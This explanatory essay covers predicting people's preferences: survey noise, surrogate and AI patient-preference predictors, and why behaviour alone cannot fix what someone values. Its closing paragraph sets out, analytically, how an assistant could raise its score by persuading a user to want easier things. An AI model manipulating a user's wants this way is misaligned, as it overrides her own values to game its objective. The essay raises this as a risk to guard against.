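People's answers about religion, suicide and abortion were very steady, while their answers about race, immigration and gender were much noisier. An assistant could reasonably rely on a single answer about abortion but might want to ask about immigration twice.

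The two-week figures are too high to reflect only stable views. Any real change of mind within the two weeks would push them below the older estimates, yet they were higher for 108 of the 131 comparable questions. Park and colleagues suggest that some people remembered their first answers, or that answering online made them more consistent. Memory could also have inflated the 61.2% in Twin-2K-500, though four weeks gives people longer to forget. Even if the true share were 50%, the language model would have captured only about a tenth of it.

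### Missing or unused information

With noise ruled out as the main problem, most of the missed variation must come from missing information or unused information.

Ridge regression explained 15.4% of the variation (R²), about three times as much as the language model's predictions did, so the records contained enough information to explain at least that much. Neither method predicted a further 46 percentage points or so of stable variation. Some of this could still be predictable from the records, through combinations of answers that a linear formula misses or patterns too faint to learn from about 2,000 people. The rest must depend on things that nobody asked about, such as a death in a hospice.

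Ahn and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the two, but further experiments could narrow the range. If a more flexible method trained on many more people achieved a higher R² from the same records, those records must have contained information that had gone unused. If R² stopped rising as more people were added but rose again when researchers asked each person new questions, the records had lacked relevant information. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 recovered question-specific signal accounting for 3.1% of the variance from demographic details alone, and only 4.3% when it also had people's answers to hundreds of other questions. This is weak evidence that most of those questions were the wrong ones to ask, at least for a model that had to work out their relevance by itself.

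## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

The best way to learn what someone wants is often to ask her, but doctors can't ask an unconscious patient. About a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when key medical decisions arise, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Most people never write an advance directive, which records the treatments they would accept or refuse, and existing directives often don't cover the situation the patient ends up in.

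*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. In many places the surrogate, the person who decides for the patient, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard, called substituted judgment, requires surrogates to model the patient's values.

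### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't compare a surrogate's decision with the wishes of someone in a coma, so they test the surrogates of patients who can still answer. They describe an imaginary situation to a patient and ask which treatments she would want, then separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months she is unlikely to wake up. Researchers ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

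A 2006 review combined 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates. In studies of dementia, the median agreement was 71%, according to *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. In two of those studies, however, surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard the patient talk about her values.

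These percentages, like those for AI simulations, need a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four stroke scenarios. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but Cohen's κ was between 0.18 and −0.02, so their agreement with the patients was close to chance. The table uses the study's counts to compare the surrogates with a rule that predicts the patients' most common answer for everyone.

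| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The rule did better in all four scenarios. Few families have discussed clinical trials for strokes, so this may be an unusually hard test, but partners don't do much better on more familiar questions. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with their partners' wishes. Nearly everyone, 94.6%, would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they lost capacity and were unlikely to regain it. Of the people asked about their partner's view, 81.3% were right, 8.4% were wrong and the rest didn't know. Even among those who gave an answer, only 91% were right,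 so a doctor who assumed that everybody refuses would be right more often.

People were more divided on the study's two other treatment questions, which were whether to be resuscitated after a cardiac arrest in their current health and whether to accept reduced awareness in exchange for relief from unbearable symptoms. Judging from the averages that Meier and colleagues give, people who ventured an answer about their partner were right roughly 65% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 61% of the time. Yet 82% believed they knew their partner's medical wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who felt they knew these wishes very well did get about half a question more right, out of three, than those who felt they didn't.

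Surrogates probably err partly because they attribute their own preferences to the patient. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to influence what they recommended. If so, some of their error is learning error, because a husband who set his own wishes aside could better predict his wife's from what he already knows about her.

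### A predictor built from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a crude rule could predict patients' wishes as accurately as surrogates do. American surveys had found that most people consider being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate no better than death, and that many want treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of a life they find acceptable. The rule therefore predicts, from a patient's prognosis alone, that she wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of regaining those three abilities, and that she refuses it otherwise.

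On the scenarios with enough data for a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Applying the rule also took some interpretation. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so Shalowitz and colleagues had to classify them by whether the prognosis sounded good or bad. Still, years of living with a patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule that treats all patients alike.

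The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. A large, representative sample of the public would say what treatment they'd want in various situations and give details such as their age, gender and insurance status. A statistical model would estimate how likely a new patient was to want a treatment, based on the answers of similar people. The family could use the estimate to help them decide, or in a more radical version it could replace their decision. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had been surrogates supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should control how treatment decisions are made.

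It is unclear how much the demographic details would add. They improved predictions only slightly in most of the value surveys discussed earlier, and a predictor that relies on them will usually be wrong about people whose wishes are unusual for their group.

### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version to deal with this problem. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, blog posts and health records, and ideally on answers she gave to questions about treatment while she still could. The model would predict which treatments she'd want, how much she'd want her family involved, and how certain she was about both. It might predict that S would want the feeding tube even if most women like her would not.

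*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that such a model has no useful role. If the patient's records contain relevant statements, her family and doctors would do better to read them, because fine-tuning discards when she made them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model relies on general patterns from its original training, but its answer may sound just as personal. Marchegiani would instead have an AI search the records and display the relevant statements word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

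The warning about missing evidence is serious, because a language model still answers, much less accurately, when a person's profile contains nothing on the topic. But there is a case between the two Marchegiani describes. A woman's messages may contain a hundred weak clues, such as her dread of hospitals and the way she talks about a disabled cousin, none of which would settle the question by itself. Dawes found that formulas combine weak clues better than people do, but a search tool would leave that job to a distressed family. A sensible design would probably give the family both a probability from the model and passages they can check for themselves.

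### What the tests have found so far

The first working machine-learning predictor appeared in September 2025. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models that predict whether someone would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. One model used demographics, another used facts that a hospital would probably have on record, and the third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

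The published summary does not report what share of people gave the most common answer. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best model was only about seven points more accurate.

That test compared predictions with survey answers. Nobody has tested a predictor on real treatment decisions, and no hospital had adopted one 18 years after the original proposal, according to Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) in *Patient preference predictors revisited*. They blame the design, because developers have imagined the predictor as a kind of automatic advance directive that gives the same few general preferences in every setting, but a neurological intensive care unit needs help with particular decisions at particular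 times.

The fine-tuned language model is further from use. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. As evidence that one could work, they cite the 85% figure from Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations, but that figure overstates how well the simulations predicted moral attitudes.

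Even a finished prototype will be hard to validate. Earp and colleagues suggest following people who are close to losing capacity and comparing the predictions with the wishes they state shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. This would come closer to real decisions than a survey of healthy people does. But many patients may answer differently after recovering because the illness has changed them, and those who die can't confirm whether the predictions were right.

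### How steady treatment wishes are

If patients change their own answers, nobody can predict those answers perfectly. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found 24 articles with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of wishes stayed the same over time. Refusals of treatment were generally steadier than requests for it. Seriously ill patients were steadier than older people without serious illnesses, perhaps because they had thought harder about the question.

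Applying the earlier formula for yes-or-no questions to these figures gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. If 70% of answers stay the same and the changes are pure noise, the best possible accuracy is between 70% and 82%. A surrogate who is right 68% of the time is therefore closer to that limit than the 32% error rate suggests.

A later review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems more pessimistic. It counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, so the more often a study asks, the more patients it will tend to count as unstable. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences, and seven of those ten had asked more than twice. Suppose every patient has a fixed view on a yes-or-no question and, each time she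 is asked, has a 90% chance of giving the answer that matches it. After two askings, 18% of patients will have given both answers, and after seven askings 52% will have, although nobody has changed her mind.

But noise probably doesn't explain all the changes, because some followed shifts in health, mood or understanding. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. In another, cancer patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Murali and colleagues mention a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their condition.

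Predicting a patient's broad aims may be no safer than predicting which treatments they would want. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six aims three times over 24 weeks. Most people consistently rated five of the aims as important, including comfort and independence; the exception was extending life. But nearly everyone values comfort, so this consistency reveals little about any one patient. Murali and colleagues also found no difference in how often goals and specific preferences changed.

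These changes make it harder to define what a model should predict. A woman who wanted every possible treatment while she expected to recover may want something different once she understands that she won't, and a model trained on her old messages will predict her earlier wish. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) describe the case of Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made the news in 2008. She later accepted one, and at 18 she said she was glad to have changed her mind. An accurate prediction of her refusal would not have matched what she later wanted.

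### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Some critics would object to a preference predictor even if it were never wrong. As Wilkinson and colleagues explain, substituted judgment combines a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, with the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. The critics think that respecting a patient's autonomy requires the surrogate to reach the right answer for reasons that the patient would have relied on or endorsed.

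Suppose 80% of women of S's age and education would refuse a feeding tube, and a predictor correctly infers from this that S would too. S herself might have refused because she had watched her grandmother die slowly in a nursing home. Her education would have played no part in her thinking, and she might resent anyone who used it to decide her treatment.

Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard for machines than for people. If a husband knows from a recent conversation that his wife would refuse a treatment, doctors will respect the refusal even if he can't explain her reasons. But the two cases are less alike than Earp and colleagues assume, because the husband is passing on a decision his wife had already made, while the predictor infers one she may never have made.

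They also reply that a personalised predictor would at least work from the patient's own words and choices. This helps only when those words and choices bear on the decision, for the reason Marchegiani gives. Patients may also care how others find out what they want. For example, someone might accept the use of her medical records but not her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose in advance which sources a predictor may use, or refuse it altogether. Not everyone would insist on a human surrogate. In research they cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants.

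A prediction isn't consent, as the critics say, but S can no longer decide, so the alternative to a machine's prediction is one by her husband or her parents, which isn't her own decision either. The objection is much stronger when the person could still have been consulted. One commentary on the original proposal suggested using the predictor earlier, while the person is well, to draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. The directive would then be the person's own decision, and her corrections would show how often the predictor is wrong about her.

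### When to act and when to ask

An assistant whose user is awake can check its predictions with her, and whether it should depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong act costs 10, in whatever units she likes, and interrupting her with a question costs 1. If the assistant is right with probability p, acting without asking has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Acting is the better choice when

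$$10(1-p)<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.9$$

More generally, if a mistake does c units of harm and asking a question does a units, the assistant should be more than 1 − a/c sure before it acts without asking. Suppose a question does 1 unit of harm. Making a restaurant booking that she doesn't want but can easily cancel might do 2 units, so being more than 50% sure is enough. For a mistake that does 1,000 units, the assistant needs to be more than 99.9% sure.

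The rule assumes that asking always produces the right answer. If the target is her usual view and she gives it only 90% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 2 (1 for asking, plus a 10% chance of losing 10), and the threshold for acting without asking falls to 80%. The rule also requires the probability for the particular decision. A model that is right 70% of the time on average may assign its prediction a probability of 95% in some cases and 55% in others, and it should act without asking only in the first kind of case.

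S's doctors can't ask S, so the 90% threshold doesn't apply to them. A prediction with a 70% chance of being right may be the best guide they have. They still need to compare it with the family's judgment and with the default, which in an emergency is usually to treat.

Accuracy alone can't settle that comparison, because the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Suppose 63 of 100 patients would want resuscitation and 37 would not. Suppose also that letting someone die who wanted treatment counts as 10 units of harm, and treating someone who would have refused counts as 4. The numbers of mistakes below are invented, but the overall accuracy of the model and the relatives matches the studies. The relatives in the example tend to err towards treatment, as Meier and colleagues report real surrogates often do.

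| Policy | Right | Wanted treatment, didn't get it | Refused treatment, got it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 70 | 10 | 20 | 180 |
| Follow the relatives | 68 | 4 | 28 | 152 |
| Treat everyone | 63 | 0 | 37 | 148 |

The most accurate policy does the most total harm. If we swap the weights for the two mistakes, because these patients dread being kept alive on machines more than dying, the model becomes the best choice, with a total harm of 240, compared with 296 for the relatives and 370 for treating everyone. A hospital therefore can't choose between the policies without deciding how bad each mistake is, and patients disagree about that too.

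The model does better if it reports a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose it gives S a 40% chance of wanting treatment. With the original figures, the expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4 from withholding treatment and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from treating her, so the doctors should treat her even though she would probably have refused. If the model's probabilities are accurate, using them this way can't do worse on average than treating everyone.

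Doctors can also combine the model's prediction with the family's. If the model is right 70% of the time, the relatives are right 68% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a yes-or-no answer they agree on is right about 83% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right only 52% of the time. In practice the gain from agreement would be smaller, since both are likely to be wrong about patients with unusual wishes.

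## Why predicting choices does not settle what a person values

Even a perfectly accurate patient preference predictor would show doctors only what a patient would choose, and people often choose badly by their own standards. For example, a man who wants to see his grandchildren grow up may light another cigarette. A model can predict this correctly, but the prediction doesn't show whether he values the cigarette or failed to resist it. That difference determines whether his AI assistant should order more cigarettes or help him stop.

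Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour can't by itself determine what she values. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her skills, biases and habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

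### Three explanations of a lost chess game

Suppose a woman loses a game of chess after leaving her queen where her opponent can take it. She may have wanted to win and overlooked the threat. She may have wanted to lose without making it obvious, and left the queen there on purpose. Or she may have wanted nothing in particular and moved the pieces out of habit. All three explanations fit every move of the game, but a helpful assistant would warn her about the queen if she wanted to win and keep quiet if she wanted to lose.

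Watching more games can rule out some explanations of what she wants, but not all of them. If she wins most of the games, she can't simply want to lose, but she might want exactly the results she gets, including tonight's defeat. If she sighs after losing, she might want to look disappointed. These explanations are absurd, but nothing she does during a game or afterward contradicts them.

In general, any set of values can be paired with a planner that ignores those values and always produces the behaviour the observer saw. Every possible set of values therefore fits every possible behaviour.

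A less extreme version appears in the formula for choosing between two kidney patients. Let D be patient A's score minus patient B's according to a woman's real values, and add a number b for how reliably her choices follow those values:

$$P(\text{chooses A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-bD}}$$

Suppose a person deciding which of two patients should get a kidney chooses A over B 88% of the time. In a logistic model of choice, this means bD is 2, where D is how much more she values giving the kidney to A, and b is how closely her choices follow her values. D could be 2 and b could be 1. D could also be only 0.5 and b could be 4, so she barely prefers A but is very careful. Or D could be −2 and b could be −1, so she thinks B deserves the kidney and usually picks the wrong patient. Her choices determine only the product of b and D. If b is the same for every pair of patients, asking her about a thousand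 more pairs won't separate them.

None of this makes her harder to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can predict everything she will do. The problem arises when an AI uses those predictions to decide what to do for her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the gap between how well the AI does, judged by her real values, and the best it could have done. Whatever the AI does, her behaviour fits some set of values under which its regret would be at least half the maximum possible.

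Observing people in more situations helps with a milder form of the problem. For example, a woman might take the number 12 bus every day because it stops at the hospital where her sister is a patient. A model that assumes she likes the bus itself will predict every journey until the route changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general way to make this mistake, which is to set the value of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The resulting values reproduce her behaviour perfectly but combine how much she likes an action with how much she likes what it leads to. Experiments that change people's circumstances can sometimes separate the two. But they can't rule out a planner that ignores what she wants, because such a planner can also produce whatever she does in the new circumstances.

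### Why the simplest explanation isn't always right

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to argue that this preference doesn't rule out the theory that the woman playing chess secretly wants to lose.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for all of a woman's behaviour is a million bits long. Any combination of wants and a planner that reproduces her behaviour must be at least about that long, since running it produces the behaviour. But a program in which she wants nothing and just behaves as she does is only a few bits longer. So is one in which she wants to do exactly what she does and plans perfectly. These absurd explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.

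A sensible explanation of a person's choices also has to specify which are mistakes and how serious each mistake is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that described these people properly would need to record that the digits were a distraction and how much they distorted each price. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of information beyond the behaviour itself.

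That step is the weakest in their argument, and they present it as a conjecture. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might include her goals and her errors, just as the shortest description of the planets' motion uses gravity. A sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer also questioned this assumption but found the authors' reply convincing. Another complained that the paper contained no evidence from real people, and noted that existing methods often perform well enough despite the ambiguity.

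Simplicity has a further problem that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Take the sensible explanation, reverse all the woman's wants, and reverse her planner so that she always aims for what she wants least. The behaviour is the same, and the program is longer only by the two reversals. Simplicity may slightly favour the original, but no observation can add to that advantage. If V₁ and V₂ are two explanations, then

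$$\frac{P(V_1\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(V_2\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(V_1)}{P(V_2)}\times\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid V_1)}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid V_2)}$$

and the last fraction is always 1 when both explanations predict the same behaviour. However much an AI learns about what she does, the odds between them stay where they began.

In physics, having two theories that make the same predictions causes no practical problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could distinguish the two theories, so an engineer could use either to build the same satellite. Values are different because an AI acts on them. If an AI predicts a woman's choices perfectly but has her wants backwards, it will work against everything she cares about when it tries to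 serve them.

### How people understand each other anyway

People infer what others want from their behaviour all the time, and they often agree. Nearly everyone who watched the chess game would conclude that the woman wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, people assume that someone who loses a queen and groans has probably blundered, and that someone who says she regrets a purchase probably does.

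This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes values unknowable, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because it still requires combining behaviour with something else. It also works best in ordinary cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

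The comments on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrast coffee with heroin. An AI that sees a woman drink coffee every morning might infer that she would rather not but can't wake up without it. Another AI might infer that she wants heroin, because she would seek it out once she had tried it, and that she is making a mistake by not trying it. Both inferences treat her present behaviour as an error. Almost everybody would reject the inference about heroin, so a developer can safely build that judgment into the system. People don't agree like this about the coffee, or about a woman who gives away half her income or stays in a strict religious community, so the developer's assumptions could determine what the AI concludes she wants.

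Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may have called because she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. If researchers could see that she had considered only the cards, they would have good reason to think she wanted the money. With a real person, they would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

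### Teaching a model about mistakes

Developers could write assumptions about human error into a model, but a slightly wrong assumption can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the last nights and still misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long work takes, and a model that allows for this will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A model that assumes people care too much about short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

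Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's errors instead. They simulated agents that moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to random slips. Each method inferred from an agent's movements which squares the agent wanted to reach. The researchers then planned the best route based on that inference and calculated how much of the maximum reward the route earned, judged by what the agent actually wanted. After rearranging the walls, they also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves. The table shows results for the agent that planned perfectly.

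| What the method assumed | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans almost perfectly, with exact calculations | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| The agent's wants are known in some grids | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| The agent plans well, as a starting point to adjust | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Nothing about how well the agent plans | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted the agent's moves most accurately recovered almost nothing about what the agent wanted, while the least accurate method recovered its wants almost perfectly. The latter may have predicted poorly because several moves were often equally good and it could not determine which one the agent would take. Accuracy at predicting choices can therefore be a very misleading guide to whether a model has captured someone's values.

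An assumption can also be too rigid. The method that used exact calculations earned only 8.7% when the agent made random slips. Learning from grids where the agent's wants were known was more dependable, earning an average of 89.5% across all 12 agents. These were simple simulations, though, in which each agent made the same kind of error everywhere, whereas a real person may be patient with money and impulsive with food.

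Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, dropped the planner. They trained a model on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so that it learned to infer goals directly from behaviour. It came close to the best possible score on a version of the grid test, and it could infer a simulated robot's task even from very poor attempts. Given enough examples, the method will eventually find the best available inference for any kind of behaviour, but only if people behave the same way when the model is used as they did in the examples.

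Somebody also has to supply the goals. This is easy when researchers have told a robot arm what to pick up. When the goal is a woman's view of what she owes her ageing mother, the nearest thing to a known answer is what she says about herself, such as "I wish I'd visited more often". People often say such things, and language models' training text includes many characters and real people who wanted one thing and did another. A current model has probably learned most of the everyday assumptions from this text, and would explain the lost chess game much as a human spectator would.

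However, what people say about their mistakes is still behaviour. A guest who tells her aunt she loves the scarf may just be polite, and a smoker who tells his doctor he wants to quit may just be embarrassed. A model therefore needs a further assumption about when such statements are sincere. Asking people in private, and asking them which of their statements to trust, would make that assumption more reliable, but the model would still need it.

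How much an observer can learn from a person's mistakes also depends on what the observer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studied people who are still learning to choose well. If the observer knows only that their average loss from bad choices will shrink to zero over time, their choices generally reveal which option they like best in each situation but not how they rank the others. If the observer also assumes, as the kidney formula does, that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each mistake shows how strongly they prefer one option to another.

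### Are there settled preferences to find?

Everything so far assumes that the woman wants something definite before anyone asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic doubted this. In experiments around 1970, they found that many people would choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose, and on the size of the prize when they set a price. On Lichtenstein and Slovic's view, people often construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than looking up one they already have.

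The opposing view is that people have stable values, which tiredness, question wording and inattention obscure. Goldberg's formulas imitated psychologists' judgments and were more accurate than the psychologists themselves. This fits the view well, since removing inconsistency revealed a steady way of judging. People's steady answers about religion and abortion also fit it.

People probably have settled views on some questions and form their views on others as they answer. Someone who has thought about abortion for 30 years already has a view, but someone asked to compare two strangers on eight medical and personal facts may never have considered how to weigh a year on dialysis against having a dependent child. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of their participants may have started with complicated ways of choosing and simplified them as their preferences took shape. If so, those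 participants' later answers would be better evidence of their values than their earlier ones.

A study could test the two views by asking people the same question in several ways, giving them time to think, and then asking again. If people have a stable core of values, their answers to the different versions should move closer together. If they construct their preferences, their answers may settle at different points depending on which version they saw first.

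"Irreducible unpredictability" means something different depending on whether a person has a stable core of values or constructs an answer when asked. If a woman has a stable core, enough information could in principle reveal it, though her answer next Tuesday may still be partly unpredictable because of her mood and attention that day. If she constructs her answer, there may be no core for better information to reveal. Averaging ten of her answers would show how she usually answers when asked that way, and another method could produce a different average.

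Constructed answers can still be easy to predict. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, a model that knew the wording could have predicted much of the difference between the two groups' answers. Conversely, a woman may have had a firm view about feeding tubes since her grandmother's death, and a model with no information about that death may be unable to predict her view. The predictability of an answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the person has settled values.

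### One kidney case, three targets

A model's accuracy depends on whether it is supposed to predict a person's answer today, their usual answer or their answer after reflection. Suppose researchers ask Nora once a day for 17 days which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A has two young children and joined the waiting list last year, while patient B has no children and has waited seven years.

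Over the first ten days, Nora chooses A eight times and B twice. On day 11 she chooses A. On day 12 she is in a hurry and chooses B. That evening a nurse explains to her what years of dialysis do to a patient. Nora reviews her reasons, decides she had given too little weight to the wait, and chooses B on each of the remaining five days. Suppose the same talk would have led her to this view on any earlier day. A model trained on her first ten answers predicts A every time.

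| Day | Nora's answer | Today's answer | Usual answer | Answer after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 12 | B | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 17 | B | Wrong | Right over 17 days, wrong over the last five | Wrong |

The model correctly predicts nine of her 17 daily answers, or 53%. Its accuracy is 100% if the target is her most common answer over the 17 days, and 0% if the target is her answer after reflection.

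Researchers can directly observe only one of these targets, today's answer, and for small matters it is usually the right one to follow. If Nora wants soup today, it hardly matters that she usually has salad. But a system that follows today's answer gives her slip on day 12 as much weight as her considered view on day 17. Her usual answer filters out slips, but it is slow to reflect a real change, and somebody has to decide how many days to count.

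Nora's answer after reflection has the best claim to represent what she values, but it is the hardest to determine. She talked to a nurse, but if she had instead met a teenager whose father died on the waiting list, she might have ended up more firmly in favour of A. Researchers could give similar people different sets of accurate information and good arguments, in different orders, and see whether they reach the same view. If they don't, there is no single reflective answer for a model to predict, and somebody has to choose which kind of reflection counts.

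### Considered changes and drift

Nora's answers alone can't show that she changed her mind for a good reason. They would be the same if she had grown tired of the study and begun to consider only the waiting time, or if a misleading advertisement about waiting lists had swayed her.

More answers can rule out some explanations. If she was tired, she should return to A after a rest, and an advertisement's effect may fade within weeks. But there is always a possible form of drift that lasts, spreads to similar cases and produces exactly the answers that careful thought would have produced. As with the rival explanations of the chess game, the data are then equally probable under both explanations, so they can't change the odds between them. Repeated answers can separate noise from lasting change, but not a considered change from an unconsidered one, because that difference lies in how the change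 came about and whether she would stand by it if she knew how it did.

Keswani and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of learning from choices. Researchers need other evidence, such as what Nora had read, what reasons she gives and whether she keeps her new view after hearing the best case for the old one. They could also tell her how her view seems to have changed and ask whether she minds. If an advertisement had misled her, she would probably go back to A when she learned that the advertisement was false. Researchers would still have to interpret this evidence, since people are often wrong about their own reasons.

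### Which answer an AI should follow

Some training methods give a person's latest answers more weight, and others treat unusual answers as errors. Keswani and colleagues point out that each suits a different kind of change. Giving recent answers more weight suits someone whose views have developed, but it would also make a model follow answers a person gave only because she was tired. They suggest presenting more cases to someone whose views are still forming and aligning the AI with the views she eventually settles on. If she instead prefers to weigh many facts in every case, the AI could follow her current views while pointing out her inconsistencies.

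When a user is available and the decision is small or easy to reverse, an assistant can reasonably default to following what she says now. When much depends on the decision, the assistant should tell her that she used to answer differently and ask which view she stands by. If she confirms the new one, the assistant should follow it even if it can't tell why she changed, because overruling her would require more confidence in any explanation of the change than her answers can justify. If she can no longer speak, the last view she confirmed after thinking about it is probably a better guide than her most recent remark or the average of everything she said.

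An assistant that can influence its user needs an additional safeguard. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that tries to satisfy a person's wants can score better by changing them. Suppose an assistant could satisfy 60% of a woman's present wants. It could instead persuade her to want things that are easy to provide, which would satisfy 100% of her new wants and 59.8% of her old ones. If it assigns a 1% probability to the new wants being her real ones, its expected score for changing her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8, or about 60.2, slightly higher than the 60 for leaving her alone. Developers could remove this incentive by scoring the assistant only against the wants she had before it acted. But the assistant would then lose points for giving her information that led her to change her mind.
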